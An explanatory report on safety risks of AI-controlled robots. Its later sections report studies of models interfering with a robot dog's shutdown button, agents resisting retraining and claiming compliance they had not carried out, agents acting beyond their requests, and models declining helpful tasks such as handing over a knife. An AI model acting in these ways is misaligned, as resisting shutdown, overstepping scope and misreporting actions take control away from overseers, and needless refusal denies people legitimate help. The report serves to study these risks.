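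RoboRisk reports the lowest figures for a leading model. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues found that Astra caused actual or potential harm in 31 of 276 runs (11 per cent). In 87 of the 276 runs, the robot should have refused the task. Even if all 31 harmful runs were among those 87, the rate for those runs would be about 36 per cent, compared with 60 per cent completed in RoboHarm. The two studies used different tasks, control software and scoring, so either figure could be typical of some real use.

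"Usually try" is therefore too strong as a general claim about models, but a weaker claim can still support the argument. If a robot accepts commands from any language model, a person with a harmful aim can choose the model least likely to refuse, and some models with open weights comply with most harmful requests. Deliberate attacks on safeguards can make refusals even less reliable. With a sealed robot, the maker chooses the model, so that model's refusal rate matters much more.

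### Removing dangerous skills

If a skill is equally useful for good and bad purposes, removing it to prevent harmful tasks also prevents useful ones. For example, a robot that can't pour can't mix dangerous chemicals or make tea. A maker might instead keep the skill and tell the model when not to use it. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, measured how much this reduces the model's usefulness in tasks that involve forceful contact with a human body.

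Researchers gave three vision-language models a picture and a task and asked for a wrench, six numbers that specify the force and twist a robot should apply. Three of the tasks were helpful ones, which were setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making a surgical incision. The other three would injure a person in the same parts of the body. The researchers counted a response as an attempt if the force was above a fixed threshold. They then repeated the test with a short safety instruction, in which they quoted Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being and told the model to stop if it might break that rule.

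| Model | Harmful plans | Harmful, with safety instruction | Helpful plans | Helpful, with safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84% | 27% | 75% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 32% | 44% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| Average | 53% | 19% | 50% | 38% |

The safety instruction cut harmful plans by about two thirds, but it also cut helpful ones by about a quarter. It still did better than a switch that turned the robot off. The loss of helpful plans varied by task, with neck massage unaffected on average and plans for the incision falling from 49 to 30 per cent.

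A second test was about how hard a robot should grip someone's wrist or neck. Harmful grips fell from 67 to 1.7 per cent (one response out of 60), and helpful grips fell from 91 to 45 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped producing helpful grips, even though two of the four helpful tasks needed only a light touch to check for a fracture. GPT-4.1 Mini produced as many helpful grips as before and almost no harmful ones.

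GPT-4.1 Mini's result matters most for the larger question. The same instruction barely reduced useful behaviour in one model but severely reduced it in another, so the loss isn't a fixed consequence of making a model safer. It depends on how well the model can tell the two kinds of request apart. The models in the study date from early 2025 and are now well out of date, and Xie and colleagues scored numbers in a response rather than a robot's movements. They also counted any forceful plan for a helpful task as helpful, even if it would have hurt the patient, so losing some of the "helpful" plans may not have mattered much.

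Removing a skill from the model itself would be cruder than a safety instruction. The maker would have to find every recording that taught the skill, and an owner could restore it by fine-tuning. Removal makes more sense for a robot with a narrow job, such as moving totes, which loses nothing if its gripper can't hold a knife. A general home robot needs nearly all of its skills.

### Checks that take account of the scene

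It would be better for the robot to refuse according to the situation, so that it will pour tea but not a dangerous mixture. There is fairly good evidence that this can work. Among the open-weight models in Nakao and Takemoto's study, larger and newer ones were generally safer. Medical training gave no significant overall benefit, and a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly only modestly reduced violations in the worst models.

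Adding a separate check has produced larger improvements. The runtime check in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* would have stopped all 15 of Astra's hazardous trials and flagged none of the harmless comparison trials. This result is encouraging but covers only three tasks.

Zhu and colleagues' system, LEASH, has had a much larger test. It adds three checks, or gates, to the software that connects a planner to a robot. The task gate checks the instruction and the current camera images before planning begins, and can end the task. The action gate reviews each movement or skill that the planner proposes. The commit gate pauses a longer skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, because a release that was safe when the skill began may no longer be safe.

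Each gate sends its question to a small, fast model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The robot continues only if the score is above a threshold. After a rejection by the action or commit gate, the planner has to find another way or give up. The planner and the gates read the same written safety policy, which users can adapt to their surroundings.

The team tried four planners on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs of each. The tasks included requests the planners should refuse and safe requests with a hazard along the way, such as a laptop in the path of a full cup.

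| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Harm fell for every planner and safe success rose, the opposite of the trade-off Xie and colleagues found. The gates added about four seconds to an average four-minute run for Astra and Sol, and cost half a cent.

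It isn't clear how much of this was due to the gates. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe requests, and the planner, which had read the safety policy, refused the rest. The written policy may therefore explain much of the effect, at least for strong models. Because of the cost, Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the gates separately. Weak planners remained a problem. Part of Luna's harm came from unstable movement, including collisions with simulated people, which judgements about meaning would not prevent.

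Astra, Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted 13 tasks on a real arm with LEASH and did no harm. With so few runs, a model's true rate of harm on such tasks could still be as high as one in five. Each model completed 11 tasks safely, and all four failed at moving a cleaver around a person's hand and at handing a person a small knife. Some lifted the arm and then declined, and others put the knife down far away. They had the same trouble without LEASH, so the gates didn't cause it. In similar simulated scenes, Astra and Sol rarely declined.

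This weakens the optimistic reading of the simulated results. The models lost their useful behaviour when a real person was within reach, though not when objects were at risk. Xie and colleagues found the downside in the same situation. Kitchen help and personal care both involve tasks done within reach of a person. A maker whose robot won't pass its owner a knife will be under commercial pressure to make it less cautious.

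Checks of this kind also work only where they can intervene. The commit gate covers only pouring and opening the gripper, so other hazards in the middle of a long VLA skill go unreviewed. Zhu and colleagues could not add LEASH to the Dream API or PokeBot's similar service because users can't modify the software around those policies. An owner who runs an open model on an open robot can leave the checks out.

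Even a check that identified every object correctly would miss some harm. The danger in RoboRisk is usually visible or evident from what the user has said, but the abuse that Hundt and colleagues studied often isn't. A robot that slips a tracking tag into a coat pocket may be helping the coat's owner find it or helping someone else follow the wearer. The movement and the camera image are the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing whose coat it was.

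## Conversion of commercial robots to military and criminal use

People have turned commercial robots into weapons for about a decade. Nearly all of those robots were small drones, used for their ability to fly, which they already had when they were sold. These conversions put an existing ability to a new use, so they are not capability drift. Robots with arms and general-purpose models could be different, because the same machine could open a door, carry a load or hold a tool on request. How different depends on how much the robot's body, its learned model and its operator each contribute to the result.

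### Drones and ground vehicles in war

Ukrainian soldiers have modified large numbers of commercial drones for combat. Righetti and Boulanin attribute this mainly to falling prices, helped by 3D printing and open-source software and hardware. Ukrainian companies now build one-way attack drones on open-source flight software, and ROS, an open-source system for civilian robots, has a military version. Armed groups such as the Islamic State have used commercial drones in war and terrorist attacks for almost as long as the drones have been cheap.

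Learned models contributed little to most of these conversions. The drone supplied stable flight and a camera, and a pilot found the target and steered. This could change, since Righetti and Boulanin warn that openly published robotics research can also be used to add vision-based navigation, autonomous targeting or swarming to existing weapons.

Armed ground vehicles in Ukraine depend on operators too. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack north of Dobropillya in which operators killed five Russian soldiers with three aerial drones and two ground vehicles, without sending any troops. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, the land-warfare specialist Robert Tollast says such vehicles now regularly evacuate the wounded, carry supplies, clear mines and, increasingly, fight. He expects them to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry.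 A walking robot would have to outperform these vehicles to be worth buying for an army.

### Four-legged robots and the makers' pledge

Ghost Robotics, an American company, displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in Washington in October 2021. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a similar armed robot during a joint exercise with Cambodia. A remote operator controlled its movements.

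*Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (Global Times, 2026) describes a robot dog with a less lethal weapon, which the company NEXWISE demonstrated at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. The robot fires a restraining net over five to ten metres, and NEXWISE proposed it for schools, hospitals and banks as well as police work. In the procedure the company recommends, the robot identifies the target, a person decides whether to fire and operates the launcher by remote control, and security staff deal with whoever is caught in the net.

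In October 2022, six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Ghost Robotics did not sign. The signatories also promised to review customers' plans where possible to prevent weaponisation, but they did not object to the existing technology that governments use for defence and policing.

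Compliance since then is hard to judge from outside. Righetti and Boulanin note that Boston Dynamics forbids customers to weaponise its general-purpose robots. At the 2026 conference, Global Times still counted Unitree among the civilian makers, separate from exhibitors with military and security products. That is weak evidence of compliance, because Unitree sells its robots widely and a buyer can add a weapon without asking. Public evidence about the other four companies is thin.

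The letter set up no inspector or penalty, and even a signatory that keeps its word controls only its own conduct. A company can cancel a customer's warranty or refuse the next order, which may deter a university laboratory or a police force but will do little to deter a militia that bought its robots second-hand.

### Foundation's Phantom

According to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*, the San Francisco start-up Foundation unveiled the Phantom MK-1 in October 2025 as a humanoid for military operations, about 175 centimetres tall and 80 kilograms. Because military tasks were part of its declared purpose from the start, it is not a converted commercial robot, and those tasks don't count as capability drift.

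Foundation sent two of its Phantom humanoid robots to Ukraine in February 2026. Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, cites a *Time* report that they were initially sent to support reconnaissance at the front, and that Phantom can handle small arms from pistols to rifles. Mike LeBlanc, a Foundation co-founder and former marine, argued that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

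InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes the tests in Ukraine as trials of reconnaissance and non-combat logistics. They exposed a short battery life, poor protection against water and dust, and an inability to carry heavy loads. They also showed that such a robot needs stronger joints and must be able to get up after a fall.

*军用人形机器人走向战场* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, explains that people steer today's military humanoids remotely, with either a control unit or a suit that copies the operator's movements, because no training could cover every situation on a battlefield. However, a photo caption in the article describes Phantom as able to scout and fight with a gun autonomously. In *Humanoid robots going to war?*, a reporter visiting Foundation steered a Phantom with a virtual-reality headset. It is unclear how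 much of the work in Ukraine Phantom's own software did.

Foundation presented a successor, the MK2, in November 2026. The company says the robot resists rain and dust, carries up to 91 kilograms and can learn an operation from as few as 60 demonstrations. If so few demonstrations are enough in the field, this matters more for capability drift than the robot's strength, because soldiers could teach it tasks that Foundation never tested. The company supports military use as long as a human makes the final decision on force, and it has not ruled out armed versions if the US military asks for them. For now, its defence work concentrates on logistics.

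Any large deployment is some way off. Foundation plans to start early production in 2027, but the company ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late, according to InternetUA.

### Humanoids at the World Robot Conference

Two state-owned Chinese arms companies brought humanoids to the Beijing conference. Norinco's robot, Fuxi, swung a police baton and carried a shield. 澎湃新闻 describes it as the first Chinese humanoid shown in public that can carry weapons, in this case non-lethal ones mounted on its arms.

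The aircraft manufacturer AVIC showed Fengxing-001, a humanoid robot meant to build aircraft, load missiles and fly older planes. AVIC's staff told Global Times that two or three of these robots could load a missile, a job that normally takes four to six workers. But the published specifications suggest that three robots could lift only 45 kilograms together, at 15 kilograms each, while a Sidewinder, one of the smaller air-to-air missiles, weighs about 85 kilograms. The robot's jogging speed is three kilometres per hour, which is slower than most people walk.

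Turning an old aircraft into an unmanned one normally requires extensive changes to its wiring and computers. AVIC's staff estimate that putting a legless version of the robot in the existing cockpit would cost a tenth as much. However, AVIC wants to sell the robot, which so far has only operated an aircraft in simulation, on instruction. The ability to use existing controls is still the best military argument for a human-shaped body, since nearly all existing vehicles and weapons have controls that fit human hands.

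### Hacked household robots

So far, criminals have used household robots to spy on and harass people. O'Neal, writing for the legal website FindLaw, notes that hackers have used robot vacuum cleaners to spy on people, eavesdrop and map their homes. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers.

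In a much larger exposure in early 2026, a security flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, reportedly up to 7,000, including live camera images, sound and detailed room maps, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). This shows how many homes a single flaw can expose, but it isn't evidence that anyone committed thousands of crimes.

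Crime involving delivery robots has mostly consisted of people damaging them. Public reports offer little evidence of anyone using one to commit a crime.

| Case | What the body supplied | What a learned model supplied | What a person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones in war | Flight, a camera, a low price | Usually little | Chose the target and steered |
| Robot dog with net launcher | A moving platform | Help in identifying the target | Fired the net and detained the suspect |
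| Phantom MK-1 in Ukraine | Arms, legs and sensors | Unclear | Set the task and, in demonstrations, steered |
| Hacked vacuum cleaners | Camera, microphone, wheels, network connection | Ordinary navigation at most | Broke in, watched, listened or shouted |

The history of conversions is good evidence that people will misuse whatever robots are cheap and available. But none of these cases depended on a model that had learned to do many kinds of physical task, so they offer little evidence about what robot foundation models add.

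### What does a general-purpose robot add?

Someone with a harmful aim will usually choose the easiest method. The risk a robot adds is therefore the difference between what that person can do with it and what they could do with the best alternative, such as going in person, flying a cheap drone or using an existing weapon. A robot that does the job worse than a drone adds very little risk, even if it is frightening.

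Simpler machines are currently better suited to military use than humanoids. In *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, Parakilas (2026) argues from Ukraine's experience that wheeled systems keep decisive advantages in cost, endurance and survivability. Amir (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, because factories can produce simple machines cheaply and in volume. 澎湃新闻 estimates that a military humanoid costs from several hundred thousand to more than a million dollars, which makes it too expensive to lose the way armies lose drones.

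Batteries are another weakness. The same article puts the running time of a military humanoid under full load at four to six hours, and often less. An army would also have to carry heavy spare batteries to the front and recharge the empty ones, and a bullet through a lithium battery can start a fierce fire. Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* reports that Robert Griffin, a humanoid researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, told the BBC that six hours would be "very impressive" if Foundation could deliver it.

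Griffin's deeper objection concerns uncertainty. A soldier may have to jump through a window without knowing what is on the other side, land on uneven ground and start work at once in an unfamiliar building. Opponents can also defeat an AI system by behaving oddly. Tests of general robot models support him. In the RoboColosseum trials, which took place outside combat, no model completed a task on a humanoid, even after extra training.

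Better hardware will solve some of these problems. The MK2 is supposed to fix, within the same year, several faults found in the trials in Ukraine. But wheeled vehicles and drones are also improving, and a humanoid has to catch up with them as well as improve on its own earlier versions.

Household robots have some advantages over flying drones inside buildings. A drone is noisy and can't turn a door handle. A household robot is already indoors, has a charger, and is something the occupants expect to see there. It also doesn't need to be fast or survive gunfire, so most of the objections to using such robots on the battlefield don't apply. The main one that remains is unreliability.

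Someone who takes over a household robot remotely avoids most of the risk of injury, arrest and recognition that a burglar or an abusive former partner faces by going to the house. Hacked cameras and door locks already allow remote spying and entry, though, so the robot adds the ability to handle objects. So far, few private homes contain a robot that can do this well enough to be useful.

General models reduce the engineering a wrongdoer has to do, and language models help beginners get unfamiliar robots running. But Righetti and Boulanin believe that any motivated person or group can already build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. If they are right, lack of skill was not stopping determined attackers, so robots that are easier to use make little difference to them. Such robots may still tempt less determined attackers, who would never build a weapon but might type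 an instruction to a robot.

The strongest case that learned models add to the risk rests on the number of robots one person could control. Remote control takes roughly one operator per robot, so taking over 7,000 robots would require about 7,000 operators. A model that can carry out instructions given in words removes that limit. Even an unreliable model could then do harm on a large scale. If 7,000 home robots with mechanical arms received the same harmful instruction and only 5 per cent carried it out, 350 would succeed. This is an illustration, not a forecast. No fleet of that size is in homes today, and the robots might all fail for the same reason or their model might refuse.

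Such fleets may soon exist. China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97 per cent of the world's total, according to *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026). That is twice Zhou's estimate of the number that went into use worldwide in all of 2025, although shipments and robots in use are different measures.

### RAND's analysis of hijacked robots

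*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, makes the most detailed case for worrying about the number of robots in use. It considers what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, took control of robots already in homes, workplaces and streets. It compares a compromised robot to an insider, such as a disloyal employee, who is already past the locks. It warns that a software update or a successful hack may be enough to make millions of robots obey an enemy.

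One analysis sorts the harm from hijacked robots by who is responsible. An individual might stalk or assault someone with less risk of being identified, an organised group might run a campaign of terror, and a hostile state might attack infrastructure on a national scale. The analysis excludes robots that a state builds for its own wars, so it applies to hijacked home robots but not to Phantom.

One argument is that a general robot is more dangerous to lose control of than a specialised one, because a hacker can only make a robot do what it is capable of doing. A hacked vacuum cleaner can spy and get in the way, while a hacked humanoid could do many of the things an intruder in the house could do. Growth in *C*, the set of tasks a robot can complete, therefore makes a hack more dangerous even if nobody ever uses the new abilities legitimately.

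The argument is sound within its scope, but the catastrophic examples depend less on general-purpose robots than the title suggests. In the main scenario, a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, much of the disruption comes from hijacked road vehicles, trains and drones. Those are specialised machines, and the damage would come from their size, cargo and number. Robots with hands add more to the smaller scenarios, such as intimidation or assault at home. Vermeer and colleagues give no probabilities, so their work is useful for identifying weak points but not for deciding how much a government should spend on them.

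One proposed remedy is to apply the principle of least functionality from computer security, under which a maker includes only the hardware and software that the intended job requires and justifies every addition. A robot that doesn't need to grasp things would have no gripper, and one that works slowly would have weak motors. Another proposal is for robots to accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, which would make it much harder to change thousands of them at once over the internet.

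Limiting a robot's capabilities is cheap and sensible if it has a single job, but it conflicts with the reason for buying a general-purpose robot. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few, if any, capability restrictions would have no economic cost. One of their suggestions, a ban on AGI in robot controllers, also conflicts with commercial practice, since companies already connect their most general models to robot arms and legs. Their proposal to forbid civilian robots from carrying weapons has fewer costs, but it would restrain only people who follow the law, not those who build armed robots in secret.

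### Export controls and geofences

Governments have long used export controls to keep civilian goods with military uses away from hostile buyers. Roboticists may have to check whether these rules cover their work, but Righetti and Boulanin point out that robotics, unlike nuclear and biological research, has no regulation of its own for dual-use risks and little guidance on them.

Export controls work best on things that are rare, physical and hard to make. Cheap drones are physical, but they are common and easy to make. Models and software are even harder to control because anyone can copy them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their control lists, generally exempts software in the public domain, so a freely downloadable robot model may cross borders without a licence. Humanoids are also difficult to control because nearly all of them come from China.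 American export rules can restrict some components and software, but they can't stop a Chinese company from selling a finished robot to a third country.

Righetti and Boulanin prefer measures between full openness and secrecy, such as releasing work in stages, limiting its functions or giving access only to people whose identity the developer has checked. These would slow casual misuse until somebody leaks or republishes the material.

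Geofencing is meant to limit where a robot goes rather than who owns it. The robot's software contains a map of forbidden areas, such as airports, and prevents the robot from entering them. Vermeer and colleagues propose a version in which every mobile robot carries a receiver and sensitive sites broadcast a signal that keeps robots away. The operator of a refinery could then protect the site without waiting for each manufacturer to update a map.

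The receiver would help against lost robots, careless owners and perhaps hijackers who control only the robot's higher-level software. It would do less against an owner who can remove it or change the robot's program. Righetti and Boulanin report that armed groups in the Middle East have already found ways around no-fly zones. The receiver also adds a radio channel through which an attacker might send false commands, so it would need strong protection.

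A geofence offers almost no protection in a home because it only restricts where a robot can go. A kitchen robot is supposed to be in the kitchen, and the danger comes from what it does there.

### The American restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Devices on this list can't receive that approval. A group of national security agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement and sent its conclusions to the FCC the day before. By law, the FCC must follow such findings.

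The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the agencies' two reasons. The first is that dependence on foreign robots creates a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the American economy and national security. The second is that foreign robots create a cybersecurity risk, because hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans and help foreign intelligence services, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". Neither reason involves owners arming their robots or models acquiring abilities that their makers never declared.

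The agencies cited incidents to support this. Besides the flaw that exposed thousands of home robots, K&L Gates lists a weakness made public in September 2025 that let an attacker take over Unitree robots and scan for others nearby, so an attack might spread from one humanoid to the next. A report in April 2025 identified an apparent built-in back door in a foreign four-legged robot that gave camera access and full control. These cases support the concern about hijacking fairly well, but they don't show that foreign manufacture is the cause, since an American robot with equally poor security would be just as easy to take over.

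The definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), can sense their surroundings, have a network connection above a modest speed and run software for functions such as navigation or remote control. This includes humanoids and robot dogs, but also many vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. It excludes fixed industrial arms, although they run some of the same general models. It also excludes aerial drones, because the FCC had already put foreign-made drones on the list in December 2025.

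A foreign-made robot can still be sold if the Department of War (the Pentagon) grants it conditional approval. A robot is also exempt from the listing if American-made components make up more than 65 per cent of the value of its parts. These exemptions suit a policy meant to move manufacturing to the United States, but it is less clear that they suit the aim of making robots secure, because the share of domestic parts does not measure the quality of the software.

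Earlier experience suggests that such a listing can change what people buy. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 per cent year on year after the drone maker DJI went on the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. But the robot rule covers only new models, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). People can keep the robots they have, shops can still sell models that the FCC approved earlier, and federal purchases are unaffected. A separate bill, passed by the House of Representatives in July 2026 as part of the annual defence act, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*.

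Foreign robots that already have approval can receive certain software updates under a waiver lasting several years, while hardware changes need separate permission. The waiver is useful because it lets makers repair security flaws, but software updates are also the most likely way for a robot to gain new abilities after its sale.

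## Actions that nobody asked for

Hacking and harmful instructions both start with a person who wants the result, whereas unplanned autonomy means that a robot chooses steps, goals or durations of action that no person specified. A robot "chooses" in this sense whenever its model's output settles something that the instructions had left open or forbidden, whether or not any intention is involved.

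A robot's autonomy may not match its capability. A surgical robot may be extremely precise and still move only when the surgeon moves the controls. SmolVLA, a small VLA, is much clumsier but moves without being told to. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) compared six models in a simulated kitchen, and SmolVLA had the lowest success rate on ordinary instructions. When the researchers left the instruction blank, SmolVLA still moved its arm in all 200 trials, and in 198 of them it touched the stove first.

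Mistakes are different from actions that nobody asked for. The robot dog in "Claude plays robotics" charged at a glass door because of a reflection, but it was pursuing its assigned task.

### Four levels

| Level | Example: an owner tells a home robot to clear the table |
|---|---|
| 1. A new way to do a requested task | It stacks the plates, although its human teachers always carried them one by one |
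| 2. An unrequested step | It also throws away the letters beside the plates |
| 3. Continuing after the task or the permission ends | The owner says "stop", but it takes the remaining plates to the sink first |
| 4. Pursuing resources or avoiding shutdown | It keeps its owner away from the off switch until the table is clear |

The levels measure how far a robot departs from its instructions, which doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the robot is. A small departure, such as trying a new grip, can crush someone's finger, while a larger one, such as only arguing against shutdown, may hurt nobody.

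Level 2 has the least clear boundary, because most tasks include steps that nobody mentions. The audit scheme for software agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) separates the core of a request from "necessary collateral" and "scope expansion". Moving a chair to reach the table would be necessary collateral, and throwing away the letters would be scope expansion. The scheme is more lenient towards an agent that asks first. Telling the user afterwards helps only if the action is reversible, and a robot's actions are less often reversible than those of a program that edits files.

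### Unrequested tasks

Level 1 is common and mostly welcome. π0.7's new way of gripping cloth on the UR5e arms is an example.

At level 2, the clearest evidence comes from VLAs given no instruction. Jang and colleagues tested six models in a scene with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate, and 200 starting arrangements. With a blank instruction, all six models started moving in every trial. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 per cent of trials, and π0.5 had the highest rate. The tasks completed most often differed between models. Given impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", two versions of GR00T completed some real task in 61 and 73 per cent of trials.

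The cause is probably the training data. Each recording begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The network therefore has no examples of waiting.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a related failure. When researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 runs. The paper also reports no successes in 500 runs without an instruction, which seems to contradict Jang and colleagues. The two studies may have counted successes differently. In Jang and colleagues' trials, π0.5 nearly always completed some task, but it completed the one originally assigned to that scene only 9 per cent of the time.

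These models were trained on a narrow set of simulated tasks. A broader model such as π0.7, which follows unusual instructions better, might wait more reliably, but Jang and colleagues did not test it.

The researchers tested three remedies. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six models, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. A software gate compared the model's first planned movements with those for a blank instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five models but not for π0.5, where it also blocked 22 per cent of genuine instructions. Extra training on examples of holding still ended the unrequested tasks for blank and meaningless instructions, but in some versions the arm still drifted. The training did not help when the instruction named an object missing from the scene.

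A maker could block all movement until a command arrives. That would prevent the robot from moving when the instruction is blank, but not when its microphone picks up a stray sentence from a nearby conversation.

Planners, by contrast, add steps to fill gaps in what people ask for. Most of the evidence comes from software agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks that they could complete without exceeding their permission. When the researchers removed the statement of what the user had authorised, the rate of out-of-scope actions by Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 0 to 17.1 per cent. People who ask a robot to tidy a room will seldom list the drawers it should leave shut, so their requests are closer to the ones without that statement.

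### Household trials

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes six tasks related to delivering butter, such as finding a package and taking butter to a person. Six models attempted each task five times, and three people steered the robot through the same tasks with the same tools. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of its attempts, and the people averaged 95 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, because language models have since improved greatly at robot control.

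One task tested whether the robot would wait for a person to confirm that they had taken the butter. The models passed in 3 of 30 attempts. After announcing the delivery, Grok 4 chose to wait only six seconds before sending the robot back to its charger. People attempting the same task passed only 67 per cent of the time, so the messaging system may have contributed to the failures.

In another incident, a model tried to warn the staff about some stairs by driving a robot closer to photograph them, which nobody had asked it to do. This would have been harmless with better control, but the robot went over the edge.

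The robot's standing instructions also told it to find "the best possible position to be of assistance" when it had no tasks left, which meant choosing its own goals. Nobody planned in detail what it did next, but a person had asked it to take initiative. Makers who write such prompts share responsibility for the result.

The best-known episode from the office is weak evidence of self-preservation. The charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was low, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of theatrical text about an existential crisis. But it was trying to dock because it had been told to. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models.

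They then used the robot's low battery to pressure it, offering to fix the charger if it sent a picture of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 refused but gave the laptop's location. Andon Labs' informal account, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, adds that Claude's picture was very blurry and that the model probably did not understand that the content was confidential. The test had no comparison runs on a full battery, so it cannot show whether the offer made any difference.

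### Stopping and shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, tested whether a language model controlling a robot dog would allow the robot to be shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model was assigned to patrol a room, receiving images from the dog's camera and sending movement commands. Pressing a red button in the room would shut the robot down at its next action. After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

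With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. Some of the interference took place in the robot's software, so it needed no physical skill. The model could interfere this way because the button worked through software that the model could change. A button that cuts power to the motors directly would not depend on that software.

Researchers disagree about why models do this. Schlatter et al. (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. These were software tests in which a shutdown notice interrupted a series of maths problems.

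Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test with a different conclusion. When told in advance to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning was about finishing the maths or saving its work. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even when the researchers said they would wipe and replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the task. The team concluded that the model was confused about priorities and that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive.

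One reader replied that theorists had predicted exactly this behaviour, since the model resisted shutdown in order to finish its task. Both sides can accept the data, but they differ over the remedy. A clearer instruction may be enough if the model was confused, but if it reasons this way in general, each new situation could need its own instruction.

More recent models usually stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task, although the worst rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent. When they failed to comply on the two standard benchmarks, most of the models carried on working without refusing, which is level 3 rather than level 4. Some said that the task came first or was nearly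 finished.

In these tests, a model could check whether a stop request came from its authorised operator. Without that check, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one benchmark rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Other models stopped too readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files. Stopping too readily is usually acceptable in a home robot, because it should stop for a child or a visitor as well as for its owner. Exceptions include a robot helping someone down the stairs.

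*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more worrying picture of the same Gemini model. In its tests, a simulated person asked software agents to make decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept retraining or hand work to a replacement. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such a change in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 64 per cent, but in ShutdownMod the model had failed to comply with at most 1.1 per cent of verifiable stop requests. SurvAIval adds pressures, such as the threat of deletion, and counts open argument and delay as resistance. A model can therefore obey a direct order to stop and still resist a change when someone leaves the decision to it.

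The newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of self-preservation in SurvAIval, at 4 per cent, so more capable models do not necessarily resist more. In 43 per cent of self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but had not taken the step it had promised or claimed to take. A robot's maker would therefore need to check the robot's actions as well as its answers.

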